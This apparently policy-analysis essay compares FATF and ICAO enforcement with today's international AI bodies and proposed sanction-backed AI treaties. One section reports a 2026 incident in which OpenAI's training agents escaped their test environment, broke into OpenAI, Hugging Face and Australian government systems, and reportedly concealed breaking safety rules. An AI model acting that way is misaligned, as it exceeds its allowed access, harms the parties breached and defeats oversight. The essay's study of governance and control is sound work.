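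The lists also mainly affect weaker countries. Kida and Paetzold counted 78 countries that spent time on the grey list between 2000 and 2017. No G7 member has ever been on it, though some middle-sized economies have, including South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

The United States shows how a large country can avoid pressure. In 2016, evaluators rated it non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership because people could form American companies without naming the real owner. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting under it. The United States scored well enough on other recommendations to avoid being listed, so FATF did not bend its rules. A listing would probably have achieved little anyway, because banks can stop doing business in Haiti much more easily than in New York.

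### Russia's suspension from FATF

In June 2022, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FATF barred Russia from leadership posts and from decisions about standards, evaluations and membership. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, the first suspension in its history, and confirmed in February 2026 that the suspension still stands. *FATF Public Statements* (2026), from Malta's financial intelligence agency, the FIAU, reports that FATF also called on countries to watch for attempts to get round the measures that protect the financial system.

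As at CERN, members withdrew a benefit because of the war. They did not claim that Russia had failed an audit, and it had done fairly well in its 2019 evaluation. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, without success. FATF normally decides by consensus, and its members include China and India, which have kept trading with Russia.

The suspension ended Russia's say in FATF but did not require banks to treat Russian customers differently. Governments imposed the serious financial costs by freezing about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cutting major Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment-messaging network.

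### How ICAO sets standards and audits governments

ICAO, a UN agency in Montreal with 193 member states, was founded under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its Council of 36 states adopts standards on matters such as pilot licences, aircraft maintenance, runways and accident investigation.

Article 38 of the Convention lets a state depart from a standard that it finds impracticable, or where it thinks a different rule is necessary, but the state must notify ICAO immediately. When the Council amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules to match has 60 days to say so. ICAO then informs the other members. Many governments have been slow to file these notices, which weakens the system because foreign pilots and regulators need to know where local rules differ.

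Article 33 gives countries a reason to meet ICAO's standards. Members must accept each other's pilot licences and certificates of airworthiness, but only if the issuing country applies at least ICAO's minimum standards. If a country falls below the minimum, others have a legal reason to turn its aircraft away.

Since 1999 ICAO has audited how governments supervise aviation. It examines eight areas, including legislation, licensing, flight operations and airworthiness. Auditors ask several hundred standard questions, such as whether the regulator employs enough qualified inspectors, and ICAO publishes each country's percentage of satisfactory answers. The world average is about 70 percent.

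ICAO can also declare a "significant safety concern" if a government lets an airline or airport operate below minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk. It warns all member states and publishes the concern if the government does not fix the problem quickly. At first ICAO kept most audit results confidential, but in 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed to make them public.

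### American ratings and the European list

ICAO cannot ground an airline, but countries can refuse to let it land. In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York and crashed, killing 73 people. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess whether other governments enforce ICAO's standards. It puts countries that do in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States, with extra inspections, but they cannot add new ones. US airlines also may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

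The European Union created its list of banned airlines after an Egyptian charter plane crashed near Sharm el-Sheikh in January 2004, killing 148 people, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already banned the airline over safety problems, but the French passengers did not know this. Since 2006 the European Commission has published a single list for the whole EU. The Commission can ban one airline, or every airline from a country whose regulator it does not trust. In June 2025 the list covered 169 airlines, 142 of them from 17 countries with inadequate oversight.

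ICAO supplies the standard and much of the evidence, but the FAA and the Commission make their own decisions, so a poor ICAO score does not automatically lead to a ban. This arrangement has affected larger countries than FATF's grey list usually does. The FAA downgraded Israel in 2008, India in 2014 and Mexico in 2021, and all three later recovered their ratings. Mexico took about 28 months, as long as Monaco spent on the grey list.

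### Thailand's downgrade and recovery

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found that its regulator had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Thai aviation had grown quickly, and the regulator had too few inspectors to keep up. Japan and South Korea responded within weeks by refusing new flights and charters from Thai airlines. In June ICAO published a significant safety concern, and in December the FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2. The European Commission reviewed the case that month but did not ban any Thai airline.

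Thailand's military government set up a new civil aviation authority and hired British experts to help it. The authority then re-examined every international airline and suspended international flights by those that had not yet passed. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017.

The FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade. Thai Airways had stopped flying to the United States shortly before the downgrade, so the rating did little immediate damage and the government probably felt less urgency. Flights to Japan and South Korea mattered more. The case supports the view that a government repairs its oversight fastest when its airlines are losing business they already have or badly want. It also shows why technical help matters, since a regulator without trained inspectors cannot hire and train them quickly, whatever the penalty.

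### The finding on flight MH17

ICAO's Council can also rule on disputes between members, and in 2025 it ruled against Russia. On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case in March 2022 under Article 84 of the Convention, arguing that Russia had broken Article 3 bis, which forbids the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

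On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that the claims were well founded. According to ICAO, this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between members. In *ICAO Council* (2025), the Government of the Netherlands explained that it and Australia then asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate over reparations, and to supervise the talks itself so that they would follow a timetable and produce results.

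According to the American Society of International Law, the Council adopted its formal decision on 30 June, and Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September. Russia disputes the Council's jurisdiction, the law it applied, its procedure and its findings of fact (AP, 2025). Article 89 preserves the freedom of action of states affected by war, so one legal question is whether the Convention applies at all. In *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?*, Pezzano (2026) asks whether that protection extends to a state that started the war.

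Under the Convention, an appeal suspends a Council decision of this kind until the court rules. *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), from the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ, reports that the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said in November 2026 that the decision was frozen and the case had reached the merits. She called the Council politically biased and under Western control, and accused investigators and courts of ignoring Ukraine's role when they blamed Russia. A Dutch criminal court and the European Court of Human Rights also examined the evidence, and both found that the missile came from territory under Russian control.

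If the court upholds the decision and Russia still refuses to comply, the Convention requires ICAO's Assembly to suspend Russia's vote. Strictly speaking, ICAO therefore has some enforcement power, but losing one vote among 193 is a small penalty for a government already fighting a major war. Russia has also lost influence in ICAO through elections to its Council. It failed to win a seat in 2022 and 2025, and did not stand in November 2026, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН's *Россия после двух провалов даже не решилась баллотироваться в Совет ИКАО* (2026).

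A more ordinary safety problem had faster consequences. In 2022 Russia put hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft on its own register without the owners' consent and let airlines fly them without valid certificates. The EU banned 21 Russian airlines over this in April, the FAA downgraded Russia the same month, and ICAO declared a significant safety concern in June. Most Western countries had already closed their airspace to Russian planes, so these steps had little additional effect. But the Russian news site RBC reported that China had also begun to refuse the re-registered aircraft. China has not punished Russia over MH17 or the war, but it had its own reason to care about aircraft without proper papers.

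### When other people will enforce a finding

| | FATF | ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None in treaty law | Chicago Convention of 1944 |
| What it measures | 40 recommendations and 11 outcomes | Several hundred questions about oversight |
| Public result | Ratings, grey list, black list | Audit scores, significant safety concerns |
| Who acts on it | Banks, investors, financial regulators | Aviation regulators in other countries |
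| Why they act | To avoid fines and extra costs | To avoid crashes, and blame for them |

Both systems depend on outsiders being able to measure compliance with a standard. An auditor can count a regulator's inspectors or a prosecutor's confiscations, and another auditor should get a similar answer. The MH17 case was different because the Council had to decide who was responsible for a single attack while the accused government rejected the evidence.

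Audits also have to be repeated. Monaco and Thailand had a reason to keep reforming because inspectors would return and a good result would end the restrictions. Without further visits, a country could let its reforms lapse once the restrictions ended, and banks and regulators would gradually stop trusting the ratings.

Gatekeepers, the banks and regulators that control access, must gain by acting on an audit's result. In the repeated game between two states, a state that punished the other for cheating also hurt itself, so it was tempted to forgive. By contrast, a large bank saves money by dropping a small, risky customer, and an aviation regulator protects its own passengers by keeping out an unsafe airline. Nobody has to organise a coalition or persuade its members to accept a loss. But gatekeepers follow their own interests, so banks may drop charities that FATF wants them to serve.

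The country also has to need what the gatekeepers control. Iran has been on FATF's black list for most of the list's existence and has not completed most of its 2016 action plan. It recently ratified the UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing, as FATF had long asked, but with reservations that FATF considers far too broad. American and UN sanctions already keep most foreign banks away from Iran, so even full compliance with FATF would bring few of them back.

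## The international AI bodies that already exist

No finding by an international AI body has yet had consequences like those of a FATF list, which leads banks to drop customers, or a bad aviation audit, which leads regulators to restrict airlines. The bodies that exist in late 2026 review research, compare test methods, collect reports from companies or bring governments together. They cannot fine a company or enter its offices uninvited. The oldest in the table dates only from 2023.

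| Body | Start | Members | Who pays | Access to AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | 2023 | Independent experts, with advisers whom governments nominate | Mainly the British government | None of its own |
| Network of government AI institutes | 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Each government, for its own institute | Open models, and others mostly by company consent |
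| G7 reporting framework | 2025 | Companies that choose to report | The companies, with the OECD as host | None |
| UN scientific panel | 2025 | 40 experts | Existing UN budgets and donors | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | 2025 | All 193 UN member states | Existing UN budgets and donors | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 2026 | About 36 signatories | Unclear | None announced |
| US–China incident channel | 2026 | Two governments | The two governments | None announced |

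### The UN panel and its first report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, without a vote. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research and publish one report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. The reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and they may not cover military uses of AI. The Assembly provided no new money. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited donations.

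The agreement among governments broke down when the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. Ukraine objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions. The members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and two are American.

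The panel first met in March and finished a preliminary report in about three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. The report also cites a study which found that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the systems would be able to complete tasks three to eight times as long by the next annual report.

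The panel warns that clear evidence of a danger may arrive too late for policymakers to act on. It counted more than 40 types of instruments for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. Most countries also lack the expertise to test the most capable models themselves. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* explains that they therefore depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose about safety. The panel depends on these disclosures too, because the resolution gives it no right to examine a model.

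The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that they made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The UN has also stressed that the panel will not set rules or enforce standards (UNRIC, *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*). But the panel's report does lean towards some policies. It calls platforms for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical", and presents one based at the UN as a promising option.

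Avoiding recommendations probably helps the panel survive, given the American objections, but it also makes the panel less useful to governments. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel helped governments by telling them which substitutes worked and what they would cost. An AI panel could provide the same kind of help without telling governments what to choose, but the first report contains little of it.

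### The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past the limits on their test environment. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the incident the subject of its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September as world leaders gathered in New York.

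The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws two lessons in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The graver one is that today's training methods can produce agents that have aims nobody gave them, break safety rules they have recognised, and conceal doing so. The brief doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It adds that stopping these agents doesn't prove that humans could stop more capable ones. Instead of recommendations, it offers options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

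The panel produced the brief in about two months, which partly answers sceptics of its speed. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from a conservative American think tank, predicted that bodies built on consensus among countries would be too slow for AI. But the panel released the brief in an unedited version, and the Council on Foreign Relations points out that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

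The brief relies on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, which tests AI systems. This makes the panel much weaker than the scientists who needed no cooperation from the producers to discover the secret production of CFC-11. If a company kept a similar incident to itself and no victim noticed, the panel would have nothing to report.

There is little sign that the brief has changed anyone's conduct. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate that month, compared with five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But the breach had been public since July, so governments did not need the panel to learn of it.

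### Whether the panel is independent

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, including Virginia Dignum, who sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. It has published no declarations of its members' interests. In its report, the panel also refers to a "broad consensus" without showing where members disagreed, although its mandate includes documenting disagreement. Tucker and colleagues say none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

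The panel members' interests matter because four of the 40 have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

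The founding resolution addresses part of this criticism. Candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep doing so. No more than two members may share an employer or nationality. But the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures, so outsiders cannot check how the panel handles a conflict. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' disclosures in a searchable database, and the panel could do the same without new authority from governments.

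The panel's independence from governments looks stronger. Tucker and colleagues asked in July whether governments could filter the panel's reports, as they can with IPCC summaries. The panel's September press release says its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". UN University employs the panel's editing staff, but they report to the panel on content. However, the UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments had not wanted to place it there. Governments also left the panel's procedures vague because they could not agree on them. In February, Britain asked the new members to agree on procedures and publish them.

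By doing without the IPCC's line-by-line approval, the UN panel gained speed and freedom, but governments can more easily disown its reports.

A second dispute concerns the panel's definition of AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares this definition with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped the words "human-defined" in 2023, though the EU's AI Act still describes a system "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The panel's definition mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio fears that policies based on it will overlook the people who build the systems.

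The omission probably has little effect. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the same report attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. Nobody's legal liability depends on the panel's wording, though it would if a legislature copied that wording.

The brief revived the argument in October. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because their fixed goal and weak limits made a harmful shortcut the logical route. They say calling this misalignment shifts blame from a company to its product, when ordinary liability law could deal with the company. They also object to phrases that attribute human motives to the agents.

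The brief says that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which results from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Tucker and colleagues reply that other passages go further, such as the claim that agents "willingly" gave up a reward for the benefit of the group. They are right about that language, but the two explanations are compatible, because a company can be negligent and its training can also produce behaviour that it did not want and cannot reliably remove. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful, but they would still have to work out how to train an agent that keeps to its instructions.

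The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, considers the UN panel redundant because UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union already work on AI.

### The International AI Safety Report

The panel's reports overlap with an older series, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. The British government commissioned it at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had 75 contributors, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have commented on drafts. Bengio explains in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that governments asked for a report without policy recommendations.

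The experts published the second full edition in February 2026, before a summit in New Delhi. It focuses on risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. At the summit, Bengio named the rise of AI agents as a main change since the 2025 edition, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). These agents can work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another, which makes them harder for people to supervise. Within months, OpenAI's agents did several of these things. The United States, which had supported the 2025 edition, did not support this one.

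Governments have made some use of the International AI Safety Report. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. According to Tanner and colleagues, its reporting rules draw on both the report and California's own expert study. They also summarise a private discussion among officials and experts, some of whom said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law and shape how China tracks incidents.

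The Californian case is the clearest example of an international AI body influencing a binding rule, and the IPCC's findings entered British and Dutch law by the same route. But California had been debating such a law since early 2024, before the report's first edition appeared, so the report probably affected the law's details more than its existence. In China's case, the shared categories show that officials read the report, but not that they or the companies acted differently.

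Participants in the same discussion saw agreement emerging across international forums, partly because the Safety Report and the UN panel identify many of the same risks and gaps. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from two teams working separately, because Bengio leads both groups and the UN panel cites the Safety Report as a source, including for the view that existing governance instruments are insufficient.

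### The network of government institutes

The government institutes that test AI models formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

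The members mostly work on how to test models. They need common methods because the rules of a test can change a model's score. Suppose a model completes a certain kind of task on 20 percent of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 20 percent. Another that allows ten, and counts a task as passed if any attempt succeeds, will report about 89 percent. A government that saw only the two scores might think the institutes had tested different models.

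Three joint exercises have dealt with problems of this kind. In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They ran the tests on two software platforms and examined how differences in method affected the results. NIST, the American standards agency, published lessons about the process rather than an assessment of the model.

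Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network published in February 2025. It examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The institutes translated thousands of prompts, tested two models in ten languages, and had both people and another AI model grade the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated grading both varied with the language and the type of harm. A developer that tests only in English could therefore miss failures that matter to most of the world's users.

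The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australia's Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The institutes were again mainly interested in method. The United States is not among the named participants in either 2025 exercise, though its companies build most of the leading models.

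Agreeing on common test methods is a coordination problem, so the network can make progress without penalties. Getting access to models is harder. The institutes could test Llama 3.1 without a new agreement with Meta because anyone can download it, but they usually need a company's permission to test a model it has not released.

Individual governments, not the network, negotiate that permission. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. An executive order in June 2026 set up a framework under which companies may give the US government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release, but the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. An agreement with one government gives the network's other members no right to see the same model.

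The European Union is the main exception. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a company's general-purpose model and fine the company if it refuses, but only for models offered in Europe.

### The Global Dialogue and the G7 questionnaire

The resolution that created the UN panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and all 193 UN member states could take part alongside companies, researchers and campaign groups. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computing power, skills and data. Most other groups put safety first.

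This difference helps explain why the Dialogue is unlikely to produce strict safety rules. Most governments cannot regulate a company that builds frontier models abroad, but they can ask for training and equipment. The United States, which could regulate such companies, sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and growth. In September another White House official warned that international talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

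The Dialogue's formal output is a summary by its two co-chairs, which binds nobody. The co-chairs of the second session, in New York in May 2027, are also supposed to consult governments on common priorities. A third session is not certain. In its session beginning in September 2027, the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both the Dialogue and the panel, and may decide then whether to continue them.

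The G7 has tried to influence companies more directly. In October 2023 its leaders endorsed a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing for risks before release and reporting what a system can and cannot do. Since February 2025, companies have been able to fill in a questionnaire on how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had submitted answers by the time of the OECD's first analysis that September, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese firms.

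The OECD does not audit the answers, and a company that stays out or reports badly faces no penalty. The questionnaire may still be of some use, because published answers give customers, journalists and regulators something to compare with a company's behaviour. Where consumer law forbids misleading claims, a false answer could also cause legal trouble. But the G7's interest seems limited. Its ministers updated the framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that its leaders did not mention it in the texts they adopted the following month.

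FATF also began with its members reporting on themselves, but it later added outside assessors, public scores and lists, and the G7 framework has no equivalent of these.

### The US–China channel and the Shanghai organisation

Many experts at the July discussion doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems. A small step followed in September when, after a summit between the two presidents, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported.

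The United States and China have a practical reason to want a way to communicate about AI incidents, because these incidents cross borders quickly. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed an Australian government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese government system, Chinese officials might assume that the United States was attacking them. A prompt explanation could prevent retaliation, if China believed it.

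The closest precedent is the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships and to meet every year to discuss complaints. The agreement had no penalties. Serious incidents became rarer, although relations between the two countries were also improving. Neither navy wanted an accidental war, so the problem resembled the mild case of the two-state game.

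A channel also works only if someone answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. With an AI channel, a full account of an incident may also reveal what a secret model can do. Each government will therefore be tempted to report late or leave out the most useful details, and the other will find it hard to tell when this has happened.

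China has also built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, with headquarters in that city (CADE, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization*). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026), but no Western country has joined.

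The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries build their own AI capability and narrow the gap with richer ones. They have not announced any power for WAICO to inspect companies or penalise members. Speakers at the July discussion said it was more about appearances than clear commitments, and that China has so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

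That judgement may be premature for an organisation less than five months old. If China gave members cheap computing power or early access to models, it could attach safety conditions, and WAICO would become a case of conditional access. So far China has offered cooperation without such conditions. Most WAICO members also do not build frontier models, and American companies would be outside its reach.

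### Who has acted differently

The clearest changes in companies' conduct have come from the work of individual governments. In 2025 the American and British institutes tested products from OpenAI and Anthropic and found security weaknesses, which the companies fixed. OpenAI fixed one within a business day. The companies had invited the tests and had good reason to want the flaws fixed, so these cases show what technical help can do when governments and companies already want the same thing.

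The US government has also acted against a company's wishes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its most capable models worldwide for 18 days, as Tucker and colleagues recount. They criticise the order as executive discretion without a proper legal process, but none of the international bodies could have imposed it.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 is a better example of influence without enforcement. Sixteen companies promised there to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. The 2026 Safety Report found that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks during 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so the promise can have mattered only for companies that published theirs later. A company can also rewrite its framework whenever it likes, and publishing one is much easier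 than delaying a profitable model because of it.

Otherwise, the bodies have mainly produced shared descriptions of the risks and better ways to test for them. This is shallow cooperation by the standard Downs and colleagues proposed, because nobody has had to give up much. There is no known case of a government restricting a model, or a company delaying one, because an international AI body asked it to.

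It is too early to expect much more from these bodies. The UN panel's members took office less than ten months ago, and the US–China channel is under three months old. FATF existed for eleven years before it published its first blacklist, in 2000, and ICAO began auditing governments 55 years after countries signed the Chicago Convention. Early weakness is therefore poor evidence that a body will stay weak. But FATF and ICAO dealt with banks and aircraft, which changed slowly enough for rules to catch up. If AI agents keep improving at the rate the UN panel cites, a body that takes ten years to become effective will by then oversee systems very different from those it started with.

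## Proposed AI agreements backed by sanctions

Some people who expect AI to advance rapidly want an agreement that sets penalties in advance. They are mainly concerned about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. The most detailed proposal would cap the size of training runs, put most of the world's AI chips under inspection and, as a last resort, let members bomb a data centre.

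### Why retaliation could come too late

Retaliation deters cheating only while the other state can still respond, and AI could take that ability away. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) warn that systems able to do AI research might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. A government that learned of a rival's project a year late might no longer have an effective threat to make. Penalties would also not help if the rival had already lost control of the system.

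Promises to pause have a related weakness. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but policed nobody else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A regime against superintelligence might not survive a single failure, though the nuclear regime has survived several, including North Korea's bomb. In Fuhrmann and Lupu's matched sample, a member of the NPT had a 1.14 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year. If ten countries able to build superintelligence each had the same yearly chance of trying, independently of one another, there would be a 68 percent chance of at least one trying within ten years.

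This case for enforcement depends on governments disagreeing about the danger. If they all believed that a superintelligence would escape its makers' control, none would want to build one, and the agreement would need no enforcement. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory, but they want penalties for governments and companies that wrongly expect to control a superintelligence.

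### How the "IAEA for AI" idea developed

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Congress for a new agency to license large AI models. On 22 May, as Quartz reported, he and two co-founders, Brockman and Sutskever, proposed an international counterpart. *Governance of superintelligence* called for "something like an IAEA" for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. This body would require audits, inspect systems and restrict how companies released them. Companies could start following such rules voluntarily. The three founders did not want to stop the development of superintelligence, and said that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail.

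In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that the UN Secretary-General and the Pope were among those who supported an IAEA for AI. Belfield notes that critics had no detailed plan to assess, and tries to supply one. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor large projects and help countries share the benefits. A companion treaty would stop countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips, so the agency would rely on chip-making countries to withhold them.

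The idea returned to the UN in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that a candidate for UN Secretary-General proposed rules like those for nuclear weapons. The heads of leading AI companies also asked the UN for controls. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quoted one of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as saying that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Antonelli (2026), in *Cientistas pedem órgão global para fiscalizar sistemas de IA avançada*, reported that about 400 scientists called in October for an international body to inspect advanced systems and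 isolate models from the internet.

Supporters of international control disagree about its purpose. OpenAI's founders wanted inspectors so that superintelligence could be developed safely. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal for a joint laboratory, wants governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

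### Three IAEA tools applied to AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one and asks whether each has a counterpart in AI. Most arguments about an IAEA for AI concern the agency as a whole. For each tool, Krawec considers how technically difficult it would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to use it and how soon it could be ready. Three of the tools show how much the answers vary.

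The IAEA's open-source database is the easiest to adapt to AI. Software searches the web for nuclear keywords, gathers news, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day, and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then discard irrelevant items. A public database for AI could cover model releases, patents and chip shipments. Krawec rates its feasibility as high because researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

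The voluntary reporting scheme gets a medium rating. States use it to tell the IAEA about matters they aren't legally required to report, such as some exports of uranium ore concentrate, or to report more often than they must. AI companies already publish "system cards", which describe a model's abilities and risks. They could add reports of misuse and the detailed results of attempts to break their safeguards. This needs no new technology, but it needs the companies' consent, which Krawec thinks the threat of legislation might help secure.

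Physical inventory listings get a low rating. Nuclear plants must send the IAEA an itemised list of their nuclear material, and data centres could send a confidential list of their chips, memory and networking equipment. Companies could compile such a list today, but no international body has the legal power to order them to submit it.

Inspectors need new technology to find out what chips have been doing. A bomb requires several kilograms of nuclear material, so a complete nuclear inventory is good evidence that nobody has diverted enough to make one. Counting chips would not reveal a forbidden training run, because the chips are still there afterward. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. In 2025, Scher and colleagues expected that reliable controls built into chips would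 take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they want inspectors to have continuous physical access.

Public databases and voluntary reports are the quickest to set up, but they are weak against a determined cheat, who will publish nothing or report selectively. Krawec proposes comparing several kinds of evidence, as the IAEA does. A company's declaration is harder to fake if satellite images, shipping records and inspections might contradict it.

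### The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues

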